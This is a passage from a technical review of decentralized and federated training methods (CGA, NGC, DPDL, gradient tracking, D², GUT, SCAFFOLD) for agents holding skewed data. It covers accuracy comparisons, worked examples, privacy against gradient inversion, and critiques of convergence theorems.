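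| Method | Complete, 5 agents | Ring, 5 agents | Complete, 10 agents | Ring, 10 agents | Ring, 40 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSGD with momentum | Diverged | Diverged | 10.1% | Diverged | 10.0% |
| SGP | 66.4% | 46.3% | 59.3% | 25.8% | 31.4% |
| SwarmSGD | 67.3% | 62.5% | 47.3% | 38.5% | 25.8% |
| CGA | 68.4% | 66.5% | 68.2% | 48.8% | 40.9% |
| CompCGA | 61.7% | 50.3% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 32.7% |

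CGA was the most accurate method in every column. With evenly divided data, it reached 67.9%, 67.8% and 63.7% on rings of 5, 10 and 40 agents, so splitting the classes lowered its accuracy by 1.4, 19.0 and 22.8 points. The much larger drop with 10 agents than with 5 makes sense, because an agent and its two neighbours hold six of the ten classes on the ring of 5 but only three on the ring of 10.

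The baseline, DSGD with momentum, is suspiciously weak. It failed even on the complete graph, where exact averaging should make skewed labels harmless. A likely cause is the momentum factor of 0.98, which can amplify a steady bias 50-fold. The order of the steps may also contribute. In CGA, each agent averages the old models and then adds its own momentum step, so the agents compute their next gradients at different points even on a complete graph. If the baseline works the same way, much of its failure comes from the agents' separate momentum buffers, and a smaller momentum factor might have prevented it.

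On MNIST, where the baseline is DSGD, CGA again did best, but by smaller margins. On a ring of 10 nodes, CGA reached 96.2%, SGP 91.3% and DSGD 74.5%. On a ring of 40, they reached 91.6%, 74.6% and 72.5%.

With VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, CGA reached 75.8% accuracy with 5 agents on a ring, compared with about 20% for SGP and SwarmSGD. With 40 agents, it stayed below 24% on all three graphs. It did no better when the data were evenly divided, although DSGD with momentum reached about 60% in that setting. Something other than skewed labels must therefore have caused CGA's low accuracy with 40 agents.

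CompCGA reduces each entry of a gradient to its sign and multiplies all the signs by the average absolute value of the entries. The vector (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2), for example, becomes (−0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The sender keeps the error, here (−0.1, −0.1, 0), and adds it to the next gradient before compression. Each entry takes one bit instead of 32. In the table, this compression lowers accuracy by between 7 and 16 points.

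### Averaging instead of projecting

Aketi, Kodge and Roy (2022), in *Neighborhood Gradient Clustering*, replace the quadratic programme with weighted averages. Their method, NGC, also uses the gradients that an agent computes for its neighbours. Agent i steps along

(1 − θ) Σ_j w_ij g_ji + θ Σ_j w_ij g_ij,

where both sums include the agent itself and W is symmetric. (The paper writes α for θ, which has nothing to do with the Dirichlet α.) The first sum averages gradients of different models on the agent's own data. The second averages gradients of the agent's own model on different data. Aketi and Roy later used the same two comparisons for their cross-feature loss, with features in place of gradients.

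Only the second sum requires agents to return gradients. With θ = 0, an agent computes gradients at its neighbours' models but sends none back, so the method needs no more communication than DSGD. For quadratic losses, the first sum equals the agent's own gradient at the weighted average of the models in its neighbourhood. The agents therefore compute their gradients at points closer together, which addresses one cause of bias in the merged model. However, the first sum contains no information about other agents' data.

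For the two agents with minima at 0 and 4, with η = 0.1 and weights 0.9 and 0.1, the effect is modest:

| Method | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSGD | 1.875 | 3.375 | 2.625 |
| NGC, θ = 0 | 1.865 | 3.486 | 2.676 |
| NGC, θ = 1 | 2.196 | 3.345 | 2.770 |

The improvement is small because each agent gives its neighbour's gradient a weight of only 0.1, the same as its neighbour's model. If both weights were ½, NGC with θ = 1 would give each agent the exact global gradient at its own model, and both agents would settle at 3. CGA's projection would instead give them a zero gradient anywhere between the two minima.

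Aketi and colleagues tested NGC on agents connected in rings, again with the classes split between them. The image networks used EvoNorm. They report the merged model's accuracy, averaged over three runs. The larger networks in the table are ResNet-18 (11 million parameters), which classified full-resolution photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and DistilBERT (67 million), which classified news articles.

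| Method | Data sent, relative to DSGD | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 10 agents | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 20 agents | ResNet-18, Imagenette, 5 agents | DistilBERT, news, 4 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSGD | 1 | 31.66% | 31.94% | 65.43% | 91.54% |
| NGC, θ = 0 | 1 | 66.02% | 50.74% | 73.15% | 91.70% |
| CompCGA | 1.03 | 73.63% | 66.34% | 84.65% | 93.54% |
| Compressed NGC | 1.03 | 78.50% | 72.62% | 85.44% | 93.50% |
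| CGA | 2 | 79.98% | 75.13% | 85.00% | 93.42% |
| NGC | 2 | 84.02% | 81.26% | 85.85% | 94.11% |

NGC beats CGA by 4 to 6 points with ResNet-20 but by less than a point in the last two columns. With VGG-11 on rings of 10 and 20, the two are practically tied at about 79.5%. The simpler average does at least as well as the projection in most tests. Aketi and colleagues attribute this to CGA's bias towards the self-gradient, an explanation that fits the example with the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1).

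The gap between DSGD and the full methods is harder to interpret because, at least in the tests with a five-layer network, CGA and NGC used Nesterov momentum of 0.9, while DSGD and NGC with θ = 0 used none. The comparison between DSGD and NGC with θ = 0 is cleaner, and the 34-point gain with ResNet-20 on the ring of 10 is surprisingly large for a method that brings in no new data. The quadratic example doesn't explain a gain of that size. The gain may depend on how far the models move apart when each agent has data from only one class.

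Training details also strongly affect accuracy. On a ring of 10 agents with one class each, Esfandiari and colleagues report 48.8% for CGA with a small convolutional network. Aketi and colleagues, using a similar network with EvoNorm and smaller batches, report 73.0% for CGA and 47.7% for plain DSGD. Well-tuned DSGD therefore came within about a point of the original CGA result. Neither paper tested quasi-global momentum.

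The convergence theorem for NGC gives a rate of 1/√(nK) only if the data differences ζ² shrink in proportion to 1/√K. But ζ² depends on the data and the model, so training for longer does not reduce it. The proof also requires a step size above (1 − β)²/(βL), while the stated rate requires the step size to approach zero as K grows. These two step-size conditions conflict in long runs, so the experiments are the main evidence for the method.

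### Traffic, computation and waiting

CGA and NGC send one model and one gradient to each neighbour per round, twice the traffic of DSGD. For ResNet-20 on a ring of 5 agents, Aketi and colleagues report a total of 254 GB per agent over all of training, against 127 GB for DSGD. Compressing the returned gradients reduces this to 131 GB, because only the models are still sent at full precision.

Agents could instead use the extra traffic to communicate with more neighbours. With 20 agents and the five-layer network, DSGD on a torus sends as much data as NGC on a ring. NGC on the ring reached 73.4%, DSGD on the torus 50.1%, and NGC with θ = 0 on the torus 64.6%. Cross-gradients seem to be the better use of the traffic here, although the difference in momentum also favours the full method.

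Compression does not reduce the computation, because an agent still computes one gradient for itself and one for each neighbour, or three per round on a ring and five on a torus. In a D-Cliques network of 1,000 agents, where each agent has about 19 links, it would compute about 20. CGA must also store all the cross-gradients before it can solve its programme, while NGC can add each one to a running sum as it arrives.

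Waiting for replies also adds delay, because a neighbour cannot start computing a cross-gradient until it receives the agent's model, and the agent cannot take its step until the slowest neighbour has replied. DSGD can avoid much of this delay by exchanging models while the agents compute their gradients. NGC with θ = 0 has to wait for the models but not for replies.

### What a gradient reveals

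An agent that returns a gradient reveals something about its data. Suppose the batch contains a single image and the features are never negative. A gradient step then raises the last-layer weights of only the correct class, so anyone who sees the gradient can identify the label. Gradient inversion attacks go further and search for an image that would produce the observed gradient.

The models exchanged in DSGD also carry such information, but an attacker has to extract it from the difference between successive models. A cross-gradient arrives separately, and its recipient knows which model it was computed on. A dishonest agent could also send a model designed to make the returned gradient reveal more.

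*DPDL* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) responds to this risk with differential privacy, which ensures that changing one item in the data raises the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant δ. A smaller privacy budget ε gives stronger protection. The factor is 1.3 for ε = 0.25, 7.4 for ε = 2 and about 3,000 for ε = 8. This ε is unrelated to the target accuracy in the convergence bounds.

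In DPDL, an agent computes a separate gradient for every image in its batch and shortens any longer than a fixed limit, to limit each image's influence. It then averages these gradients, adds Gaussian noise and sends the result to its neighbour. The recipient compares each noisy cross-gradient with its own gradient using cosine similarity S. It adds a share of its own gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + e^S), which is 0.27 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0.73 if they point in opposite directions.

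A cross-gradient may conflict with the self-gradient because of noise or because the neighbour has classes that the agent lacks. This correction relies on cosine similarity, which cannot distinguish these causes, so it pulls the agent back towards its own data even when the neighbour's data may be the most useful.

DPDL also needs much more communication than DSGD. In each round, an agent sends each neighbour four model-sized messages (its model, the cross-gradient, its updated model and its momentum buffer), whereas in DSGD it sends one.

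### The accuracy cost of privacy

Yuan and colleagues compared DPDL with a version of CGA that adds noise to its gradients. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.25.

| Graph | Method | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring, 10 agents | DPDL | 61.4% | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| Ring, 10 agents | CGA with noise | 56.7% | 55.9% | 53.9% |
| Ring, 30 agents | DPDL | 55.4% | 53.4% | 46.4% |
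| Ring, 30 agents | CGA with noise | 54.5% | 46.7% | 24.4% |
| Complete, 30 agents | DPDL | 70.5% | 67.3% | 55.6% |
| Complete, 30 agents | CGA with noise | 50.1% | 45.7% | 29.4% |

Tightening the privacy budget from ε = 8 to ε = 2 lowered DPDL's accuracy by 4.0 points on the ring of 10, 9.0 on the ring of 30 and 14.9 on the complete graph. The total loss from privacy must be larger, since ε = 8 already involves noise, but Yuan and colleagues do not report accuracy without noise. On MNIST, a much easier task, DPDL still reached 91.1% accuracy at ε = 0.25 on a ring of 10.

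Noise degrades CGA badly on the larger networks. At ε = 2 on the ring of 30, CGA did worse than a noisy version of DSGD, which reached 42.5%. One likely reason is that averaging several gradients cancels some of their noise, while CGA's projection stays as close as possible to a single noisy self-gradient.

The comparison may also be unfair, because part of DPDL's lead may come from where it limits gradients. DPDL limits the gradient of each image, whereas the noisy CGA limits only the average over the batch. With batches of 216 images, a single image could change the result up to 216 times as much in the noisy CGA, which would then need far more noise for the same privacy budget.

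Yuan and colleagues also attacked their own method with gradient inversion. Without noise, they could recognise objects in the reconstructed images. They compared the reconstructions with the originals using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. On the ring of 10, noise lowered it from 0.20 to 0.05 on MNIST and from 0.09 to 0.02 on CIFAR-10. These values are low even without noise, so the test gives little evidence about how the method would withstand stronger attacks.

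The formal guarantee should cover those, but the noise it requires depends on the ratio of clean to noisy gradients during training, which agents do not know in advance. The guarantee protects individual items but not the overall mix of labels, which a hospital may also want to keep private.

### Nothing from beyond the neighbourhood

Agents receive cross-gradients only from direct neighbours, so in the earlier ring with two blocks, half the agents receive them only from their own class. Information about the other class still has to reach these agents through gossip, as in DSGD.

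This case does not arise in Aketi and colleagues' experiments, because they arranged the data so that no two neighbours shared a class. Their label split is as extreme as possible, but the arrangement suits a method that learns from neighbours. Even so, NGC's accuracy with ResNet-20 fell from 88.5% on a ring of 5 nodes to 81.3% on a ring of 20.

Agents could also send their models to more distant agents and wait for replies, but every additional hop would add traffic and computation. Gradient tracking uses information from beyond the neighbourhood with less traffic and computation, because agents pass on a running estimate of the whole network's average gradient.

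## Tracking the network's average gradient

In gradient tracking, each agent keeps an estimate z_i of the network's average gradient alongside its model. The agent updates its model using z_i instead of its own gradient. In every round it averages both its model and z_i with those of its neighbours, so it sends twice as much data as in DSGD. But it computes only one gradient per round, fewer than methods with cross-gradients.

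### Two lines and an invariant

Write the agents' models side by side as the columns of a matrix X, their estimates as the columns of Z, and their latest batch gradients as the columns of G. For a symmetric W, Liu and colleagues give one round as

X ← (X − ηZ)W

Z ← ZW + G_new − G_old.

The first line is DSGD with Z in place of G. The second averages the estimates between neighbours, then adds the change in each agent's own gradient. G_old contains the gradients at the models before the first line is applied, and G_new contains those at the models after it. In the first round, Z equals G.

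The average of the estimates always equals the average of the agents' latest gradients:

1. The two averages are equal at the start, because Z equals G.
2. Multiplying Z by W leaves its average over the agents unchanged, because W is doubly stochastic.
3. Each round therefore changes the average estimate by the average of G_new minus the average of G_old.
4. The average gradient changes by the same amount, so the two stay equal.

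This argument requires no assumptions about the losses, the data or the density of the graph. It also holds for noisy gradients, but the estimates then follow the noisy average. The merged model moves against the average of the local gradients, as it does under DSGD. Tracking improves the merged model only indirectly, by bringing the agents closer together so that they compute their gradients at nearly the same point.

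### Both agents reach the minimum

Suppose the gradients are exact and the models and gradient estimates have stopped changing. The second line then reduces to Z = ZW, so all estimates are equal on a connected graph. They must also be zero, since otherwise the merged model would still move. The first line then becomes X = XW, so all models are equal too. By the invariant, the average gradient at this shared model is zero.

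For the earlier two agents with minima at 0 and 4, that model is exactly 3 for any weights, as long as the agents communicate and the step size is small enough. Their own gradients there are still 3 and −3, but neither agent steps along its own gradient.

The agents reach the minimum indirectly. With η = 0.1 and weights 0.9 and 0.1, they start at 3 and move to 2.76 and 3.24 in the first round, as under DSGD, because each estimate is still the agent's own gradient. Agent 1 drifts down to about 2.52 before turning back. Both agents are within 0.01 of the minimum after about 50 rounds, whereas DSGD leaves them at 1.875 and 3.375.

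### D² and exact diffusion

D² and exact diffusion are two names for a method that removes the same bias without a second message. Each agent uses its previous model to work out how far averaging has been pulling it. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Bias-Correction Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Algorithm with Momentum Acceleration*, describe a round in three steps:

1. Adapt: the agent takes a gradient step from x_i to ψ_i = x_i − ηg_i.
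2. Correct: it adds the difference between its current model x_i and the ψ_i of the previous round.
3. Combine: it averages the corrected model with those of its neighbours.

The correction in step 2 is the sum of all the shifts the agent has received from averaging so far. In the two-agent example, averaging first moves agent 1 from 2.7 to 2.76, so its correction is 0.06. The correction grows to 0.3, which cancels agent 1's gradient step of −0.3 at the global minimum. Agent 2's correction settles at −0.3. The error eventually shrinks by about 20% per round, compared with 11% for gradient tracking.

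Without the intermediate variables, the method is

X_{t+1} = (2X_t − X_{t−1} − η(G_t − G_{t−1}))W.

D² works only if all eigenvalues of the mixing matrix W are above −1/3, as Aketi, Hashemi and Roy noted in *Global Update Tracking* (2023). Leaving out the gradients shows why. The size of a pattern of disagreement with eigenvalue λ then follows a_{t+1} = λ(2a_t − a_{t−1}). For λ = −1/3, a pattern that goes from −1 to 1 in one round goes back to −1 in the next, so it never fades. For λ below −1/3, it grows.

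The most common test graph, a ring with an even number of agents and equal weights, lies on the boundary because its smallest eigenvalue is exactly −1/3. This eigenvalue corresponds to neighbours that deviate in opposite directions.

Hu and colleagues require all eigenvalues to be positive, so they replace W with (W + I)/2. On the ring, each agent then gives its own model a weight of 2/3 and each neighbour's model a weight of 1/6. This slows mixing, and for 16 agents p falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

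### What disappears from the rates

The next table compares how many steps are enough to bring the average squared gradient down to ε for non-convex losses, leaving out constants, the smoothness L and the initial loss gap. The middle column follows *An Improved Analysis of Gradient Tracking for Decentralized Machine Learning* (Koloskova, Lin and Stich, 2022). The last column follows the theorem in *Momentum Tracking* (Takezawa, Bao and colleagues, 2022), with momentum switched off.

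| Term | DSGD | Tracking, improved analysis | Tracking, *Momentum Tracking* theorem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient noise | σ²/(nε²) | σ²/(nε²) | σ²/(nε²) |
| Drift from differing data | ζ/(pε^(3/2)) | – | – |
| Disagreement from noise | σ/(√p·ε^(3/2)) | σ/(c√p·ε^(3/2)) | σ/(p²ε^(3/2)) |
| Starting distance | 1/(pε) | 1/(cpε) | 1/(p²ε) |

The number c depends on the negative eigenvalues of W. It is never smaller than p and is roughly constant on most practical graphs. When c is roughly constant, the improved analysis gives gradient tracking the same bound as DSGD, but without the drift term. Sparse graphs and noisy gradients still slow training.

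The older form of the bound is much less favourable. On a ring of 16, 1/p² is about 100 and 1/√p is about 3. Comparing the last column alone with DSGD's would suggest that tracking is worthwhile only when ζ exceeds about ten times the noise level σ. Both are upper bounds, so this threshold reflects the proofs more than the methods' actual performance.

The data differences do not vanish entirely unless the agents start correctly. In the first round each estimate contains only local information, and Liu and colleagues point out that the rate therefore depends on how much the gradients differ at the starting point. One round of exact averaging across the network removes even that. Otherwise, according to the comparison by Hu and colleagues, this initial difference ζ₀² enters the bound for T rounds as

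η²L²ζ₀²/((1 − λ)³T) for gradient tracking, and η²L²ζ₀²/((1 − λ)²T) for their version of D²,

where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue. The corresponding term for quasi-global momentum is η²L²ζ²/(1 − λ)², which does not shrink as training continues with the same step size. On a ring of 16, the extra factor of 1/(1 − λ) in gradient tracking is about 20, so D² has the better bound on sparse graphs. But the change to (W + I)/2 halves 1 − λ, which reduces the advantage from a factor of 20 to about 5.

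### Tracking momentum instead of gradients

Private momentum buffers amplify differences between the agents' gradients, so adding them to gradient tracking might have brought the dependence on ζ back. In Momentum Tracking, agents therefore track the average buffer. Agent i first updates its own buffer, u_i ← βu_i + g_i. It then averages its model with its neighbours' and steps along u_i − c_i, where c_i is a correction that it updates to

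c_i ← Σ_j w_ij(c_j − u_j) + u_i.

If we define z_i = u_i − c_i, this becomes the second line of gradient tracking, with buffers in place of gradients. The average direction then equals the average buffer, by the same proof. When β = 0, the method is gradient tracking.

Takezawa and colleagues prove convergence for any β from 0 up to, but not including, 1, without assuming a bound on ζ. This improves on the theorem for quasi-global momentum, which covers only values of β far below the usual 0.9. The proof assumes that all agents start from the same model and know the network's average first gradient. The guarantee weakens as β grows. At β = 0.9 on a ring of 16, the starting-distance term is about 340 times as large as without momentum, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a speed-up. Takezawa and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments to show the benefit of momentum.

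Eight agents connected in a ring trained image classifiers, and each agent had images from a limited number of randomly chosen classes. The step size was tuned separately for each method, and each setting was run three times. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Method | VGG-11, 10 classes per agent | VGG-11, 2 classes | ResNet-34, 10 classes | ResNet-34, 4 classes | ResNet-34, 2 classes |
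| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSGD | 89.7% | 70.3% | 93.4% | 87.5% | 64.1% |
| Gradient tracking | 88.1% | 82.9% | 85.1% | 81.2% | 75.9% |
| Local momentum | 92.2% | 39.6% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 27.7% |
| Quasi-global momentum | 92.0% | 77.8% | 95.6% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| DecentLaM | 92.1% | 85.2% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 89.2% |
| Momentum Tracking | 91.9% | 87.0% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 89.9% |

With two classes per agent, Momentum Tracking is the most accurate method on both networks, although its lead over DecentLaM on ResNet-34 is smaller than the spread between runs. DecentLaM also sends half as much data. Momentum Tracking leads most clearly on LeNet, a smaller network, with four classes per agent, where it reaches 70.7% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for DecentLaM and 55.3% for quasi-global momentum.

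Gradient tracking without momentum has more mixed results. It loses little accuracy as the skew grows, but on ResNet-34 it is 8.3 points less accurate than DSGD when every agent has all ten classes, still less accurate with four classes per agent, and more accurate only with two.

### Tracking model updates to save a message

Global Update Tracking (GUT) needs only one message per neighbour. Each agent stores its neighbours' models, so a neighbour can send its latest change, which the agent uses both to work out the new model and as tracking information. The agent can store the weighted sum of its neighbours' models instead of each model separately.

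In each round, agent i does the following:

1. It computes a gradient at the weighted average of its own model and the stored ones.
2. It combines this gradient with the pull of averaging into a direction δ_i, which is the update DSGD would make.
3. It adds a correction, scaled by a factor μ: the average of its neighbours' previous updates, adjusted to its own position, minus its own previous δ_i.
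4. It steps along the result, y_i, and sends y_i to its neighbours.

With μ = 0 the method is DSGD, and it is still biased for any μ below 1. Setting the changes in the update equations to zero shows that, after averaging, the models settle exactly where DSGD would leave them with step size (1 − μ)η. For the two agents with η = 0.1, μ = 0.9 would therefore give 2.830 and 3.057, the values in the earlier table for η = 0.01.

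Some graphs do not allow such a large μ. On a ring with equal weights and an even number of agents, averaging under GUT becomes unstable once μ reaches 0.2, for much the same reason as in D². Below that limit, GUT can reduce the effective step size by at most a fifth.

The convergence theorem by Aketi and colleagues fits this picture. Its bound contains the term

1248·η²L²(ζ² + (2 − μ)σ²)/ρ²,

where ρ is the spectral gap in the sense of 1 − |λ|. Because ζ² is not multiplied by anything that depends on μ, the theorem shows no benefit from tracking when data differ. It also limits μ to about 0.001 on a ring of 16.

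In experiments the gains are nevertheless large. Aketi and colleagues trained ResNet-20 with EvoNorm on CIFAR-10 over rings and tested the merged model.

| Method | 16 agents, α = 0.1 | 16 agents, α = 0.01 | 32 agents, α = 0.1 | 32 agents, α = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSGD | 72.21% | 54.66% | 62.97% | 42.58% |
| GUT | 81.86% | 70.16% | 76.07% | 60.72% |
| Quasi-global momentum | 84.21% | 79.85% | 83.50% | 69.99% |
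| GUT with quasi-global momentum | 86.44% | 81.04% | 84.94% | 72.04% |

GUT raises DSGD's accuracy by 10 to 18 points. If the rings had equal weights, a slightly smaller bias can hardly explain this gain. Faster agreement may contribute: in a test without gradients, agents on rings of 64 to 256 reached agreement faster with GUT than with plain gossip. When added to quasi-global momentum, GUT raises accuracy by only 1.2 to 2.2 points, while the spread between runs reaches 3.2 points. The gain was larger on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.01, where accuracy on a ring of 16 rose from 44.17% to 50.45%.

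### Momentum, compression and biased gradients

Several recent methods change one part of these algorithms. EDM, by Hu and colleagues, for example, adds momentum to D². In the adapt step, each agent uses a running average of its past gradients instead of its current gradient. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged, so each agent still sends one model to each neighbour. Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the influence of the initial data differences fades exponentially, leaving only an error from gradient noise. The bound roughly matches the one for D² without momentum but does not improve on it, and Hu and colleagues say they cannot yet explain the acceleration from momentum.

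DaSHCo, one of the two methods in *Compressed Decentralized Momentum Stochastic Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Optimization*, combines gradient tracking with momentum and compresses the messages, so each round still has two exchanges but they are smaller. The theorem allows any compression whose mean squared error is at least a fixed fraction below the message's squared length, such as sending only the largest entries. The squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/√T. This result doesn't require bounded gradients, an assumption the paper needs for its Adam-type method. Adding agents also speeds up convergence once training is long enough.

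Agents' gradients may have a systematic error, for example because of compression. Biased-DMT, by Xu and colleagues, tracks momentum built from such gradients. Tracking cannot remove an error that the agents share, because their average estimate contains it too. If both agents in the earlier example overestimate their gradients by 0.2, they agree on 2.9 instead of 3.

Xu and colleagues distinguish errors of fixed size from errors that grow with the gradient. The remaining error depends on ζ only when the second kind is present, because agents with unusual data have large gradients, and so large errors, even at the optimum. The theorem covers errors of the second kind up to one sixteenth of the gradient's length, and at that limit the bound includes a term of about 0.29ζ².

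Biased-DMT requires very high momentum. On a ring of 20 agents with equal weights, β must be at least 0.998, and the theoretical speed-up from adding agents applies only after about six million rounds. In a test on such a ring, using non-convex logistic regression and data sorted by label, Biased-DMT reached the lowest training loss of the four methods. Its final loss rose with the size of the error, as the theory predicts.

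### Poor results on a deep network

Lin and colleagues tested quasi-global momentum on CIFAR-10 with the ring of 16 nodes, alongside methods whose convergence bounds don't contain ζ. Some of those methods did worse than DSGD.

| Method | Messages per neighbour | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSGD | 1 | 88.88% | 74.55% |
| Gradient tracking | 2 | 87.36% | 66.16% |
| D² | 1 | 74.89% | 49.80% |
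| D², adjusted for learning-rate changes | 1 | 85.70% | 69.18% |
| Local momentum | 1 | 89.98% | 77.48% |
| Local momentum with gradient tracking | 2 | 90.38% | 78.64% |
| Quasi-global momentum | 1 | 91.28% | 82.20% |

At α = 0.1, gradient tracking is 8.4 points behind DSGD and 16 behind quasi-global momentum. Adding tracking to local momentum gains 1.2 points, less than the spread between runs. On a ring of 32 nodes, the gain is 1.1 points.

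Gradient tracking trails quasi-global momentum partly because it was run without momentum. Adding momentum raises gradient tracking's accuracy by 12.5 points, so it is unfair to compare the version without momentum to quasi-global momentum. But DSGD also lacked momentum and still did better than gradient tracking.

The learning-rate schedule explains most of D²'s failure. Lin and colleagues divide the learning rate by ten twice during training, but D² assumes a constant rate. It reuses the previous round's movement, which is ten times too large just after a cut. From then on, every round adds nine tenths of the last pre-cut step to the merged model's movement. If training settles at all, it does so where the average gradient is −9 times its value just before the cut, and that earlier value is never zero with noisy batches.

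Lin and colleagues corrected this by rescaling the old movement, which gained 19 points at α = 0.1 and 11 at α = 1, but the corrected version was still 5 points behind DSGD at α = 0.1. The mixing weights may explain part of this gap, since equal weights would put this ring exactly at the limit for D². Gradient tracking avoids both problems because its invariant does not involve the step size and it tolerates negative eigenvalues.

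**Noisy and outdated estimates** could affect all these methods, because an agent's estimate combines gradients from different rounds, batches and models. If the models hardly change and the batch errors are independent, the tracked direction on a ring with equal weights has about 1.7 times the noise variance of a plain gradient. Most of the extra noise differs sharply between neighbours, so averaging removes it quickly, and it seems too small to cause an 8-point drop by itself.

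The results of Takezawa and colleagues give some support to this explanation. When every agent had all ten classes, tracking had no differences in data to correct, yet it lowered accuracy by 8.3 points on ResNet-34 and 1.6 on VGG-11. With momentum, the drop was at most 0.8 points. If noise causes the drop, momentum should reduce it, because momentum smooths what the agents track. At β = 0.9 and the same effective step size, the change between successive momentum buffers has about 1/190 of the noise variance of the change between successive gradients. Missing momentum and noisy estimates may therefore be partly the same explanation.

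**Losses that are not smooth** would also make old gradients less useful. All the theorems assume that a small change to the model changes the gradient only a little. Networks with ReLU violate this because that activation function has a kink at zero, and even a smooth network's gradients may change quickly. No experiment here isolates this effect. But tracking worked well on VGG-11 with two classes per agent, and standard VGG networks use ReLU, so kinks alone do not make it fail.

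Poor tuning is a less likely explanation, at least for the learning rate, because Lin and colleagues extended their search whenever the best value was at the edge of the range. They took the rest of the training recipe, including the schedule, from standard practice for training with momentum, and that recipe may not suit methods without momentum.

None of this fully accounts for the disagreement between the two groups. In the tests by Takezawa and colleagues, tracking caused a fixed loss but reduced the further loss from skewed labels. In those by Lin and colleagues, gradient tracking lost 21 points when α went from 1 to 0.1, while DSGD lost only 14, so tracking made the network more sensitive to skew. Lin and colleagues also used a ring twice as large, different networks, and a Dirichlet partition of the labels instead of a fixed number of classes per agent. Repeating both tests with larger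 batches would show how much of the loss comes from noise.

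## Correcting several local steps between exchanges

The tracking methods described so far exchange messages after every gradient step. Sending a large model can take much longer than computing a gradient, so agents often take H steps on their own data before each exchange. With H = 20, they send a twentieth as many messages per gradient. But their models move apart during those steps, so drift returns even if averaging is perfect.

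### Drift despite perfect averaging

Take the two agents with losses f_1(x) = ½x² and f_2(x) = (3/2)(x − 4)² again. They start each round from the same x, take H steps with η = 0.1, and average their models exactly. Each step multiplies agent 1's distance from its minimum at 0 by 0.9, and agent 2's distance from its minimum at 4 by 0.7. With a = 0.9^H and b = 0.7^H, the agents end the round at ax and 4 + b(x − 4), so their next common model is

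x⁺ = ½[ax + 4 + b(x − 4)].

Setting x⁺ = x gives the point where training settles:

x = 4(1 − b)/((1 − a) + (1 − b)).

This is a weighted mean of the two minima, where each agent's weight is the fraction of the distance to its own minimum that it covers in one round. For H = 1, the weights are 0.1 and 0.3, in proportion to the curvatures, and the result is the global minimum at 3. As H grows, both weights approach 1, so the result approaches the plain mean.

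| Local steps H | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common model after averaging | 3.00 | 2.91 | 2.68 | 2.39 | 2.13 | 2.00 |
| Global loss above its minimum | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

A smaller step size reduces the error. With η = 0.01 and H = 10, the agents settle at 2.93. But ten steps at η = 0.01 move them only about as far as one step at η = 0.1, so without gradient noise they gain almost nothing from the extra computation.

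*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2020) proves that this is a general problem for FedAvg, the server method that averages locally trained models. For any H of at least 2, there are μ-strongly convex losses for which FedAvg's loss after R rounds is at least G²/(μR²) above the minimum, up to a constant, where G measures how much the clients' gradients differ. This holds even with exact gradients and every client taking part in every round. Gradient descent with one step per round would converge exponentially fast.

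### SCAFFOLD's correction

Ideally, a client would use the average gradient of all clients at every local step, but that would require communication at every step. In SCAFFOLD, each client instead estimates how far its own gradient differs from the average, and assumes that this difference changes little within a round. The server keeps a global direction c, and client i keeps a direction c_i of its own. A round works as follows:

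1. The server sends its model x and c to the clients taking part.
2. Each client starts from x and takes H steps along g_i + c − c_i, where g_i is the batch gradient at its current local model.
3. It updates c_i, either to a fresh gradient at x or to the mean of the gradients it has just used. The mean needs no extra computation, and Karimireddy and colleagues use it in all their experiments.
4. It returns the changes in its model and in c_i, which the server uses to update x and c.

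At the global minimum in the example, c_1 = 3, c_2 = −3 and c = 0. Both corrected gradients are zero, so neither agent leaves the minimum, no matter how many local steps it runs.

For non-convex losses, Karimireddy and colleagues show that the squared gradient falls to ε within a number of rounds proportional to

σ²/(SHε²) + (N/S)^(2/3)/ε

if S of the N clients take part in each round. The bound contains no G. If only 10 of 100 clients take part, the factor (N/S)^(2/3) is 4.6. But H reduces only the noise term, and a client could reduce noise just as well with a batch H times larger.

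For quadratic losses with all clients taking part, a sharper bound does show that local steps help beyond reducing noise. Its noise-free part is proportional to L/(Hε) + δ/ε, where δ is the largest difference between the curvature of a client's loss and that of the global loss. Local steps can therefore replace exchanges until the δ/ε term dominates. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) gives a lower bound of similar form, in which one part shrinks as clients take more local steps, while another depends on how much their losses differ and shrinks only with more rounds of communication.

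### Fewer rounds for badly conditioned losses

On strongly convex problems, the bounds for SCAFFOLD and similar methods were about κ rounds, no better than for plain gradient descent, where κ = L/μ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. Mishchenko, Malinovsky and colleagues (2022), in *ProxSkip*, were the first to prove that local steps alone could do better, without assuming that the clients have similar data. Their method, Scaffnew, also adds a correction to each local gradient, but a random draw after every step decides whether all clients communicate. With a communication probability of 1/√κ, it needs only about √κ rounds. For κ = 10,000, that means roughly 100 rounds instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, but each round has 100 local steps on average, so the total number of gradient steps does not fall.

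Mishchenko and colleagues also analyse Scaffnew on a communication graph. According to Wu and colleagues, the number of rounds scales as qκ + 1/(q(1 − |λ|)) if agents communicate with probability q. For κ = 10,000 on a ring of 16 agents, the best q gives about 890 rounds, with about 23 local steps in each. The same formula gives 200 rounds for exact averaging.

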